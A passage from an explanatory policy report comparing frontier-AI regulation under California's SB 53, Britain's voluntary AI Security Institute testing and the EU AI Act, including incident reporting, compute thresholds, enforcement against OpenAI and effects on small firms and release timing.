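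Officials may have learned more from developers' confidential summaries of risks from internal use, or from the urgent reports developers must file within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's duty to publish an annual, anonymised account of incidents does not begin until January 1, 2027, as Goodwin explains, so the public cannot yet tell whether developers have reported many incidents or none. A low number would be hard to interpret because so few kinds of incident count.

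The safety frameworks are public, but most of the largest developers had published something similar before California's SB 53 required it. Anthropic and OpenAI first did so in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. These companies also have to satisfy European rules, so one cannot credit SB 53 with everything in their current frameworks. The law clearly added a penalty for developers that break their own frameworks.

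The Midas Project, the watchdog group that criticised a16z's investments, has tried to use this. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. The wording allowed both readings, which supports the worry that companies will write frameworks loosely. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim in September that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models. This kind of promise is much easier to enforce, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

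The watchdog would have had a weaker case under general law, because OpenAI might never have made the promise, and a regulator would have had to show that breaking it misled customers. But the threatened penalty of $1 million is small for a company of OpenAI's size, since a business with $10 billion in annual sales takes in that much in under an hour.

The attorney general has meanwhile used other legal tools against OpenAI. In August, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and on September 29 he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In his November lawsuit, he called OpenAI a public nuisance and accused it of deception, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

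Deception and public nuisance both belong to general law. A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of the public. Californian cities and counties have used public nuisance law against companies that once promoted lead paint, three of which agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. Government can bring such a case without an injured customer and can ask the court to remove a continuing danger, so a nuisance claim can address a danger earlier than a negligence claim can. If Bonta wins, defenders of existing law will have a strong new example. However, the lead paint case took 19 years. The lawsuit against OpenAI came four months after an attack that was already public, so it does not show that general law would have uncovered a secret attack.

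### Britain's testers without powers

In 2023 the British government asked existing regulators to apply a common set of principles to AI in their own fields. The medicines regulator deals with medical software, for example, and the financial regulator with banks. A company that sells a health app is regulated much as it would be under general American law, but no regulator is clearly responsible for the company that trained the underlying model.

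Britain also created the AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023. It tests advanced models with the voluntary cooperation of developers, and the arrangement has cost ordinary startups nothing. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models and found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined. Neither a negligence case nor the frameworks that California requires developers to publish would have produced that information.

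But the institute depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had not given the institute access to models before release, despite promises at a summit the previous November. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls the institute's work "invaluable" and Britain a global leader in AI security research. It also notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

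The committee's report, published on November 18, identifies ten gaps across all four tests. Victims lack adequate ways to obtain redress, nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, government cannot halt a release, and developers have no duty to report incidents. The Labour government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but the committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It recommends a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, along with narrower rules for known risks and criminal penalties for misuse.

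The government has started less ambitiously. On October 12 it said it would look at how companies could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers hospitals, utilities and other essential services. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also describes two pilots in which AI helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. That work protects the public against attackers whichever developer's model they use, including models that British law could not regulate. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, urged developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," but he had no general power to stop a release.

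Within days the government proposed a clause that could change this. In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says the clause would let ministers inspect developers anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and impose sanctions on those that refused. A developer could count as a critical supplier under the bill if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith objects that the government introduced such a broad power late in the bill's passage, leaving Parliament little time to examine it.

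This trigger depends on who uses the model, unlike a threshold for computing power or revenue. A small developer could face inspection because a power station relied on its software, while a laboratory with a far more capable model but no revenue or British customers might avoid it. That makes some sense for protecting power stations, but it would be a poor way to find the most dangerous models. Small suppliers would also need to know what makes them "critical" before they sign a contract.

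Britain's approach is hard to copy. The committee attributes the institute's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and Australia's institute was still hiring staff at a time when its work might have been useful. Developers may also cooperate partly to avoid legislation, in which case the voluntary system works better while the threat of a law remains.

### The European Union's rules for models

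The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models, as well as particular uses of AI. Its rules for these models began to apply in August 2025 and have two levels.

Under the European Commission's guidance, a model normally falls into the lower level if it exceeds an indicative threshold of 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Models that can perform only a narrow task are excluded. The developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models can skip most of the documentation.

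The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must also test it for dangers and reduce them, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add a smaller model to this group if it is capable enough or has enough reach. That power partly addresses Newsom's worry about small but dangerous models.

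The EU's rules give different answers from American law for some of the invented companies used earlier to test the thresholds.

| Company | EU model rules |
|---|---|
| A recipe app that runs on another company's model | Outside |
| A legal-software firm that uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune a model of 3 × 10^26 | Outside |
| A translation company that trains its own model with 10^24 operations | Outside if the model only translates; lower level if it can do many other things |
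| A laboratory with no revenue and a model of 2 × 10^26 operations | Upper level once it offers the model in the EU |
| A laboratory with $8 billion in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations | Upper level |

The legal-software firm's position is much clearer than it is in California. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original computing, which here would be 10^26 operations. Even then, its duties cover only the modification. If the firm doesn't know how much computing the original took, it can use a third of the 10^25 threshold instead, and its modification would still take less than 1/300 of that amount. But the rule also won't cover someone who fine-tunes away a model's safeguards with little computing.

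The laboratory without revenue mostly escapes the American rules for large developers. It would have to meet the strictest rules in the EU's AI Act, but only when it put a model on the market. A developer that trains and uses a model internally in California may never come under the Act.

The Act eases the burden on small firms but does not exempt them. It calls for simpler ways for them to comply with its rules for foundation models, and it offers simplified paperwork and priority access to regulatory sandboxes to those that sell high-risk applications. It also caps their fines for breaking most other rules at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. The original text did not extend that cap to the foundation-model rules, for which the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A startup with €5 million in annual turnover could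 in theory be fined three times that amount. The Commission probably wouldn't demand that much, because it has to keep fines proportionate, but investors may still notice the figure.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. It also extended some of the relief for small firms to companies with up to about 750 employees. The duties on foundation models, which are aimed mainly at large developers, stayed largely the same. The EU thus delayed the rules most likely to burden application startups, which fits the evidence that rules on use cost small firms more.

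Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, restrict or recall them, and impose fines. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to judge enforcement. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later.

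As written, the EU's rules require developers to report more than California's do. A serious incident can include serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, even if nobody is hurt, and developers that signed the code of practice have promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. The Hugging Face attack looks like the kind of event these rules should cover. But a model still in testing may not be on the market, so lawyers could argue that the duty to report had not begun. OpenAI might therefore not have had to disclose the attack even under the EU's rules, the broadest of these laws.

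The rules may also affect when Europeans get new models. Smith cites a finding by GovAI, a research group, that compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. Britain had no frontier law, so such a law cannot directly explain its 7 percent. If Britain is a fair guide to what would have happened in the EU without the AI Act, the Act accounts for at most four of the EU's 11 percentage points.

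That comparison could understate or overstate how much the AI Act delays launches. A developer worried about the Act may postpone its British launch too, because it treats Europe as one market. But existing privacy law also causes delays. In 2024 Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish privacy regulator asked it to pause plans to train on users' posts, more than a year before the Act's model rules applied. A startup in Lyon that wants to build on a new American model has to wait whichever law causes the delay, although it has done nothing that either law regulates.
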